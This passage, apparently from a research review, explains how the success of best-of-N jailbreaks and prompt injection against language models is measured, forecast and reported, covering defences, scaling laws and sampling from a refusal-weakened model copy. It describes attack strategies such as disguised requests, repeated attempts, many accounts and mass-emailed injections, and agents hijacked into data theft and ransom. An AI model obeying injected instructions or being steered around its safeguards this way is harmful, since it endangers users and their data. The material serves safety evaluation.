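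SAGE had the opposite weakness, because disguising the request defeated it even when the prompt stayed the same. The disguised prompt got past SAGE on 67 requests, but only 24 of them led to an answer with specific, usable details.

SAGE is vulnerable partly because its verdict is sampled at random, so each attempt gives the model another chance to misjudge the request. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 in a new set of runs, the disguised prompt succeeded on 16 requests instead of 59. Without a defence, the number fell only from 96 to 83. The researchers recommend a separate check whose verdict does not vary between attempts.

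Such a check can be stronger than SAGE on one model and weaker on another. With SelfDefend, which runs its check on a separate model at temperature zero, the attack broke 21 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, far fewer than with SAGE. On Gemma-2-9B, it also broke 21 requests with SelfDefend, but only 12 with SAGE. The study did not measure how many harmless requests each defence refused.

The share of attempts that a defence stops can be a poor guide to how well it protects against repeated attempts. In 10,000 attempts against each defence on Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% and Llama Guard stopped 95.6%. However, the roughly 20 harmful answers that SAGE let through were spread over 12 requests, while the roughly 440 that Llama Guard let through were all on 10 requests.

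### Combining input and output checks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured both types of check on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack Anthropic's Claude. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. An improved version wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The 0.5% is an average over the sample, so it doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

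Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences against several kinds of attack, with a fixed number of attempts for each kind, between 5 and 80. They did not test a best-of-N attack with random changes. On two older models, a pair of input checks reduced attack success by 82.3% on average, a pair of output checks by 83.7%, and all four together by 94.6%. If the two pairs' mistakes were independent, the combined reduction would have been about 97%, so attacks that get past one pair are probably more likely to get past the other.

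The four checks also protected two newer small models, reducing attack success by 92.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, they blocked 8.0% and 7.2% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, which are designed to resemble harmful requests. Without the checks, neither model refused any of these prompts. A lighter pair of input checks blocked only 1.2% of them and still reduced attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%.

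An output check also has to act before the user has seen anything harmful. Hughes and colleagues attacked Cygnet, a commercial system with several defences. The ordinary best-of-N attack succeeded on only 5% of requests, but it succeeded on 67% after they adapted the instructions given to the model. Cygnet's defence had interrupted most of the answers that the judge flagged, but often only after harmful information had appeared.

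### Evidence on newer models

None of these studies ran a best-of-N attack with thousands of random changes on the leading models of 2026. Luo and Han partially tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, by repeatedly sending 100 unaltered harmful requests at a temperature of 1. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 5% with five attempts to 9% with 80, and from 7% to 11% on GPT-4o. The results of Hughes and colleagues suggest that altering the prompts would have raised the rate much further, at least for GPT-4o.

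Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested more recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. He disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as encodings and role-play, for a total of 46,956 attempts on each of two models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers (0.17%) and Claude Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%), counting only those that at least four of five AI judges confirmed. An attack that rewrites its prompts in response to refusals succeeded far more often, on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to the later Fable 5.1.

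Simple disguises therefore rarely work on these models in a single attempt, but the test doesn't show what thousands of random changes would do. If Fable 5 had a 0.036% chance of answering harmfully on every attempt at every request, 10,000 attempts at each request would succeed on 97% of them. If the same average came entirely from 17 requests that always get a harmful answer under one disguise, more attempts wouldn't succeed on any others. Telling these cases apart requires many attempts at each request.

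Some current models also resist attacks much better than others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that the last two are harder to attack reliably. However, a technique that works once in a thousand attempts would not count as universal but could still be enough for a best-of-N attack.

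## Estimating rare harmful answers from limited samples

Even if none of n answers to a prompt is harmful, the probability p of a harmful answer may be above zero. The probability that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all n answers are harmless, we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. This bound is 3% after 100 harmless answers and 0.03% after 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, an article on small clinical trials, gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/n.

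The bound assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers to ask, when a drug trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

It also matters whether the n answers come from one prompt or many. If 300 different prompts each get one harmless answer, the average probability of a harmful answer across such prompts is probably below 1%. But a few of the prompts could still be very likely to produce harmful answers, because one answer is weak evidence about any single prompt.

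Showing directly that a harm probability is below one in a million takes three million harmless answers. Researchers need far fewer if they assume a pattern in how harm probabilities vary between requests, or if they sample from a model that gives harmful answers more often.

### Why the success rate rises slowly across requests

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N overestimates the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in N attempts when p is an average over requests with different probabilities. Suppose one request has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt and another has a 0.2% chance, so the average is 10.1%. With that average, the formula predicts an 88% success rate after 20 attempts. The actual rate is 51%, because the first request has a 99% chance of success and the second only 4%. The formula applies the 10.1% average to every attempt, but the requests that still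 haven't succeeded after several attempts are mostly those with a low probability.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this effect in the best-of-N data of Hughes and colleagues. For each request, the chance of still having no harmful answer fell exponentially with N. The average over all requests fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in N divides the share of requests that still have no harmful answer by the same factor.

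Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts depends, at large N, on how many requests have a harm probability close to zero. This share falls as N^(−b) if the density of harm probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law in this data. The attack broke every request to that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

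### The Beta-mixture law

A common way to describe probabilities that vary between requests is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Its density at p is

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability one. The mean is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have a harm probability very close to zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used this distribution to explain how repeated attempts help models solve mathematics and coding problems. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied it to attacks.

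To find the expected share of unbroken requests after N attempts, Feng and colleagues average (1 − p)^N over the distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N, so the integral is another B function:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, gives B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β) / Γ(α + β). Substituting this in gives

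1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The table uses the exact formula with α = 0.5 and β = 20, which give a mean harm probability of 2.4%. For comparison, it also shows the success rate if every request had that same harm probability.

| Attempts per request | Every request at the mean | Beta(0.5, 20) |
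|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 22% | 19% |
| 100 | 92% | 59% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 96% |

The approximation gives 56% at N = 100, which is slightly too low because β is not small compared with N. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which brings the result back to 59%.

The parameter α sets how fast the share of unbroken requests falls as the number of attempts, N, grows. Making ten times as many attempts divides that share by about three at α = 0.5 and by ten at α = 1. With a small α, an attacker therefore needs many more attempts to break the last requests. Feng and colleagues say in one place that a small α makes the risk grow quickly with N, but their formula implies the opposite.

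### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

To estimate α and β, Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each request, count the successes and choose the values that make those counts most likely. They then start from the measured ASR@n and use α to extend the curve:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example above, a measured 59% at 100 attempts would give a forecast of 87% at 1,000, close to the exact 86%.

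The method was tested on 159 HarmBench requests with twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, it forecast ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a naive forecast that used each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. The naive forecast treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as impossible to break, although the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt could be as high as 3%.

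Forecasting was easy in five of the twelve combinations, where the true ASR@1,000 was above 98%. In the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points for the new method and 17.2 for the naive one. The new method's largest error was about six points, for random changes to the prompt against GPT-4.1 mini.

Feng and colleagues also forecast how many attempts an attack needs to break 95% of the requests. For random prompt changes against Llama-3.1-8B, they forecast 466 from 200 attempts, and the true number was 484. For another attack on the same model, they forecast 382 from 200 attempts, and the true number was 320.

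Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also recommend fitting a Beta distribution to the counts. They criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to the success rates on a logarithmic plot. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. A power law may also appear only at large N, so a line fitted to the early points can have the wrong slope.

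Kazdan and colleagues suggest spending more samples on requests with few successes, since these determine the curve at large N. Under simplifying assumptions, the best number of samples for a request with success probability p is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2N−1), which is highest when p is 1/(2N). To forecast ASR@1,000, a tester would therefore sample most from requests with a success probability near one in 2,000. The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so they keep sampling the requests that look hardest. In simulations with a few very hard problems among many easy ones, this was much more accurate than equal sampling. On real data, they could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the Beta fit.

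### The dispute over the curve

Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with the power law

−ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

When the success rate is near 100%, −ln(ASR@N) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so this formula agrees with the Beta-mixture law, with b corresponding to α. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are consistent with the formula. The success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 74% after 6,000, so −ln(ASR) fell from 0.89 to 0.30, which gives an exponent b of about 0.27. With that exponent, −ln(ASR) would be 0.26 at 10,000 attempts, a success rate of 77%, compared with the observed 78%.

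Forecasts based on the first 1,000 attempts missed the final success rate, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, by an average of 4.6 percentage points across models and across text, image and speech prompts. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. In some cases, including GPT-4o, the curve bent slightly, with success rising faster than the power law predicts.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks change the form of the law:

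1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here ν is the power-law exponent, and μ depends on the lowest harm probability among the requests. If some requests have a harm probability arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If every request has a harm probability of at least 1%, μ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts the exponential term multiplies the unbroken share by about 0.00004. Halder and colleagues found a power law when they sent plain requests to Llama and OLMo models. When they added text generated by the GCG or AutoDAN attacks, the unbroken share fell faster, consistent with the exponential term. Under attack, the unbroken share stayed close to a power law for a stronger GPT model but not for Llama-3.2-3B.

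Biroli rejects the fixed exponent altogether. In this model, each harmful answer has to get past two barriers, one that belongs to the request and one that depends on how the attacker has altered the prompt. For request b with alteration a, at temperature T, the harm probability is

p = e^(−A_b − η_{b,a}/T)

with a maximum of 1. The first barrier, A_b, follows a normal distribution across requests. The second, η_{b,a}, follows an exponential distribution across alterations, so most alterations meet a low barrier and a few a high one. Averaged over the alterations, the logarithm of a request's harm probability is then approximately normal across requests.

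A normal distribution contains far fewer extreme cases than a power law requires. As N grows, fewer very hard requests remain, and the exponent rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at N between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

Biroli fitted the barrier model to results from 100 altered prompts per request and used it to forecast the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by a typical factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta-mixture law. The barrier model still did better when Biroli repeated the test with stricter judging. But the fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 altered prompts, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times the largest number of attempts it forecast.

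On this account, the crossover to exponential decay is a side effect of testing a limited number of requests. Once an attack has broken nearly all of them, the average depends on the hardest one, and the unbroken share for any single request falls exponentially. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the curve turned exponential later for larger subsets.

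This is good evidence for Biroli's own data, but it does not refute Halder and colleagues, who found the exponential term with attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN. Biroli tested only random alterations and states that the barrier model does not describe these attacks.

False alarms could also produce the exponential term. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of the harmless answers to every request, even a request that never gets a harmful answer has a measured harm probability of f. The measured unbroken share after N attempts then includes a factor of (1 − f)^N. In Biroli's study, a human check of Qwen2.5-3B's answers found that 14% of those flagged by the looser judge, Granite Guardian, were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench judge. The curve for this model turned exponential after about 100 attempts with Granite Guardian's labels, but had not by 10,000 attempts with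 HarmBench's.

### What data would settle it

The three laws can agree closely within the measured range but differ greatly beyond it. In the table, each hypothetical curve starts at 1,000 attempts, with 10% of requests still unbroken.

| Law | Unbroken after 10,000 attempts | Unbroken after 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent of 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Exponent averaging 0.8, then 1.1 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
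| Exponent of 0.5 and μ = 0.0003 | 0.2% | Almost none |

In a set of 400 requests, 1.0% is four requests and 0.13% is about half a request, so chance could easily hide the difference between the first two laws. Telling them apart would require thousands of requests of the same kind, tens of thousands of attempts at the hardest ones, and human checks of the flagged answers.

Researchers should also be able to distinguish the two explanations of the crossover by adding requests. If Biroli is right, the crossover should keep moving to larger N as they add more, but if Halder and colleagues are right, it should stay near N = 1/μ. The test would have to use both random alterations and attacks like GCG, because each side could be right about the attacks it studied.

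The choice of law may matter little when most requests are already broken and the forecast extends only ten times beyond the measured range. It matters much more for predicting whether any requests will remain unbroken after a million attempts.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

All these laws extrapolate from harmful answers that have already appeared. Angell and colleagues instead make harmful answers more common and then correct for having done so. They build a less safe copy of the model, sample from the copy and give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With k answers x_i from the copy, the estimate of the harm probability is

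(1/k) × Σ_i [p_original(x_i) / p_copy(x_i)] × h(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The weight cancels the copy's preference for harmful text, so the estimate is correct on average.

Suppose the original model opens with compliance once in 8,000 answers, and 80% of those answers are harmful, so the harm probability is one in 10,000. The copy opens with compliance half of the time and then continues exactly like the original. Each compliant answer has a weight of (1/8,000) / (1/2) = 1/4,000. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 200 will be harmful, and the estimate is 200 × (1/4,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. This estimate would typically be off by only about 5% due to chance. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

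Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a direction to the model's hidden states that weakens refusals. They can also mix the copy's next-token distribution with the original's, and switch to the original after a set number of tokens. They choose the strength of the added direction, the mixing share and the switching point by searching on a tenth of the requests. On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 answers from the copy generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 answers from the original. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and can estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

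The comparison is least reliable for the rarest harmful answers. When the probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one on average. If it contains exactly one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, so the benchmark is very rough. The researchers also left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², too low to check by ordinary sampling.

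### When the copy misses the harmful answers

Importance sampling works only if the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can. In practice, the copy must also produce those answers often enough for some to appear in the sample.

Suppose that in another 0.03% of its answers, the original model in the example begins with a refusal but later gives the harmful information anyway. The true harm probability is then 0.04%. The copy rarely refuses, so it writes such an answer only once in 100,000 times. There is a 99.5% chance that none will appear among 500 answers, in which case the estimate will be about 0.01%, a quarter of the true value. If one does appear, its weight is 0.0003 / 0.00001 = 30, which adds 30/500, or 6 percentage points, to the estimate. The method is right on average only because rare, very large overestimates offset many underestimates.

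Mixing in the original model limits these weights. If the original model supplies half of the distribution at each of the first five tokens and generates all later tokens, no weight can exceed 2⁵, or 32. The weights can be much larger if the original model has a smaller share or takes over later.

A false alarm can do similar damage. In the example, an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 2 because the copy refuses half as often as the original. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 answers, that mistake adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate. This is 40 times the harm probability in the first version of the example.

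Even a precise estimate applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that needs only prompts and answers. It draws random prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps those with the most severe answers, and tries similar prompts. It then repeats the selection and search with a higher severity threshold. If three rounds each keep the most severe 10%, and 20% of the final group reach the target severity, the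 estimated probability of an answer that severe is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. They did not test for harmful answers. A similar test for harm would need a judge that scores how close an answer comes to being harmful, because their program cannot improve using only yes-or-no verdicts. The prompts were random strings of tokens, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often real users would see such long answers.

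### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A company that has tested 1,000 queries may want to know how the model will behave on the worst of 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

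A query's harm probability is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. Let Q(n) be the harm probability that one query in n meets or exceeds. The method assumes that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n. Suppose that one query in 100 has a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in n has halved the size of the exponent, from 8 to 4. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 reaches 10⁻², and one in 100,000 reaches 10⁻¹. Developers could therefore see no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 queries and still predict that one query in 100,000 would produce one at least a tenth of the time.

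To fit the law, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is nearly linear in the score at the high end. They fit the line to only the ten highest scores, since average queries provide little information about the extremes.

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training generated 100,000 queries about how to make each one. Jones and colleagues then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

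The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model look safe enough to release.

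In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence about each substance, which they could compute without sampling, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error in this test corresponded to a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

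All the forecasts assume that the queries the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. This may hold for ordinary users if the company tests on a sample of past conversations, but attackers change their queries in response to what the model does. The forecasts are also sensitive to chance because they depend on ten values. None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

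Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to estimate the harm probabilities of 7,725 reworded requests. They accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of the requests from the estimates for the other 30%, chosen at random. This split probably put rewordings of the same request on both sides, which makes prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests.

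### Rare answers at the scale of deployment

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries will produce one on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The chance of none is 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures but treat the expected number, one, as if it were the probability. The two are close only when the expected number is far below one. By the rule of three, the chance of at least one harmful answer reaches 95% at about three million queries.

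At a billion queries, the same probability would give about 1,000 harmful answers. But a harm probability measured on harmful requests does not apply to harmless ones, which make up most queries to a chat model. Suppose one query in 10,000 is a harmful request and the model answers 0.1% of those harmfully. A billion queries would then include 100,000 harmful requests and lead to about 100 harmful answers.

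The average harm probability is enough for this calculation, even when requests differ widely, because the expected number of harmful answers is the sum of the requests' individual harm probabilities. The average must be taken over the requests people actually send, and a benchmark may contain a very different mix. Even a test that matches real traffic can't rule out many harmful answers if it is small. If 3,000 queries drawn at random from that traffic produce no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the average harm probability is 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful answers per million queries.

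## What a safety evaluation should report

The same sampled answers can produce several headline figures, and the model that looks safer on one may look less safe on another. Which figure is useful depends on the situation, because a person who sends one request faces a different risk from a company whose model answers a billion requests.

### Six possible measures

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
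|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | What does the model write at temperature zero? | Every branch that greedy decoding doesn't take |
| Modal behaviour | What happens most often? | Everything less common |
| Mean harm probability | How often is a single answer harmful, averaged over prompts? | Whether a few prompts or many cause the harm |
| ASR@N | For how many requests does at least one of N attempts succeed? | How many of the N succeed, and how serious the answers are |
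| Worst answer in N | How serious is the most harmful of N answers? | How rare that answer is |
| Upper confidence bound | How high could the harm probability still be after this test? | How far below the bound the true value lies |

For an ordinary user who asks once, the most useful figure is the mean harm probability across similar requests at the product's usual settings. The model's most common behaviour is a poor substitute, because it is refusal whether the model refuses 51% or 99.99% of the time. A greedy answer shows what the user will see only if the product uses greedy decoding.

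A persistent attacker can ignore every refusal and keep the one answer that helps. ASR@N measures this risk if N is the number of attempts the attacker can make, and the worst of those N answers shows how much the attacker would gain.

A company with many users can multiply the mean harm probability by the number of requests to get the expected number of harmful answers. If its test found no harmful answers, it needs an upper confidence bound instead of a zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no prompt injection attack succeeded against browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. These attacks hide instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will encounter, up to 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

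Even that bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Willison (2026) argues that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A has a harm probability of 1% on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, and model B has a harm probability of 0.01% on every prompt. Both have a mean harm probability of 0.01%, and both refuse every prompt nearly all the time.

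| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm probability | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| ASR@100 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| ASR@1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| ASR@10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| Chance of success in 100 attempts at the weakest prompt | 63% | 1.0% |

Model A's ASR@N can never exceed 1%, because 99% of its prompts never produce a harmful answer. Model B has no safe prompts, so its ASR@N keeps rising towards 100% as N grows. For an attacker who wants one particular harmful answer and can try 10,000 times, B is by far the easier target.

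The ranking reverses for an attacker who would accept any harmful answer and knows which prompts are weak. That person needs about 100 attempts on model A and 10,000 on model B. For a company that receives a million such harmful requests, each model would give about 100 harmful answers. Model A is probably easier to fix, because blocking the weak 1% of prompts would prevent all of its harmful answers.

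A test can distinguish the two models only if it repeats prompts. With one answer to each of 100,000 prompts, either model would produce about ten harmful answers. With 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, either would still produce about ten, but model A would typically give more than one harmful answer to two or three of the prompts. The chance that model B would do this on even one prompt is about 5%.

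### The case for sampling many answers

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that tests that use greedy decoding create an "illusion of robustness". They classify each prompt by its greedy answer and k randomly sampled answers. A prompt is a visible failure if the greedy answer is harmful. It carries "concealed risk" if the greedy answer is safe but at least one of the k samples is harmful. All other prompts count as safe.

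They then calculate how much of the risk a greedy test misses:

(ASR@k − greedy ASR) / ASR@k

For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported attack success rate (ASR) is 6% with greedy decoding, and the ASR@8 is 32%, so the greedy test misses 81% (26/32) of the prompts that eventually fail.

| Model | Greedy ASR | ASR@8 | Share that the greedy test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 45% |
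| Mixtral-8x7B | 13% | 40% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

The caption to the original table refers to "our simulations", so some of these figures may not come from counting real answers. Angell and colleagues' direct counts, from 10,000 answers per request, are much better evidence for the same point.

Joshi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models have more hidden risk, but their figures support this only in a narrow sense. From Mistral-7B down the table, the missed share rises because the greedy ASR falls while the gap between greedy ASR and ASR@8 stays at 25 to 27 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill has the largest missed share but also the lowest ASR@8, so by their figures it is the safest of these models against eight attempts.

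A greedy test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may comply every time under greedy decoding even when most sampled answers would be refusals. Greedy results therefore don't give a reliable upper or lower limit on the mean harm probability.

The argument for many samples is strongest when one harmful answer is enough to cause harm and further attempts are easy to make. It is much weaker for a product that actually runs at temperature zero because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, an attack that works once will keep working.

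### Objections to worst-of-N

Without truncation, a model can in principle write any text, so with unlimited attempts every model would eventually answer every harmful request and fail a worst-case test.

The usual reply is to set a budget for the number of answers drawn. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a trillion, someone who draws 1,000 answers a second will wait about 32 years for it on average. An evaluator can reasonably ignore that answer and still worry about one with a probability of one in 10,000.

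Choosing N creates another problem, because ASR@N rises with N and no single value is correct. A developer could pick a value that favours its own model, as the example of models A and B shows. Reporting ASR@N at several values of N would make this harder, as would fixing those values before the test, based on how many attempts a realistic attacker could make.

ASR@N also counts a trivial failure the same as a serious one. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five malicious tasks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely between tasks. CAISI argues that a low success rate on data theft still deserves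 attention because the consequences are so serious.

Evaluators can answer this objection by reporting each level of severity separately. If they combined the levels into one weighted score, readers who disagreed with the weights could not recover the original results. Severity is also often disputed. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

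Companies can reduce an attacker's chance of success by limiting or detecting repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account blocked. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked only about 17% of the time, whereas with unlimited attempts they would almost certainly succeed. But an attacker with ten such accounts would succeed about 84% of the time, and companies can't block someone who runs an open model on a private computer.

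A prompt injection attacker may not need to retry. By sending one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, the attacker gets a thousand attempts, each against a different user's agent. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the chance that at least one obeyed would be 63%, and no user would see more than one attempt.

ASR@N also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who wants a working program can run each one the model writes, but someone who wants chemical instructions may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so one correct answer among 100 may be of little use. For requests like these, ASR@N can overstate the danger, and the chance that a single answer is both harmful and correct may be more informative.

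### What developers publish

Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts, mainly for prompt injection. Its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Attackers targeting Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

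In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and "the fraction of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded". For Opus 5 with thinking enabled, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Readers who saw only the first figure would probably think the model was almost immune.

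Together, the two figures also show that some scenarios are much weaker than others. If every attempt had a 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts on each scenario would break about 27 of the 40, but the attacker broke half as many.

The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken can rank models differently. When Anthropic added probes, which check material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts on Opus 5 and 0.09% on Claude Sonnet 5, but they broke four scenarios on Opus 5 and five on Sonnet 5. A difference of one scenario means little, because even a difference of three may well be chance. On Claude Mythos 5, attackers broke 8 scenarios without the probes and 11 with them, and a safeguard is unlikely to create new weaknesses.

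For direct harmful requests, the same document gives only an average. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 gave harmless responses 96.34% of the time. This figure combines results with thinking on and off, and it leaves out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. The same average could hide very different results under repeated attempts. ASR@100 would be 3.7% if the failures all came from prompts that fail every time, but 98% if every prompt had the same chance of failing.

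Anthropic sometimes has the data to narrow this range. It ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reported that Opus 5 refused 89% of the time. The remaining answers, about 67 of 610, could come from as few as seven requests or from all 61. Publishing the number of refusals for each request would show how many requests were ever answered, without new testing.

Other developers publish less. A 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 on two others. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI later published average success rates for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77%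 of attacks hidden in material an agent reads. These are shares of attempts, so they don't show how likely an attacker who keeps trying is to succeed.

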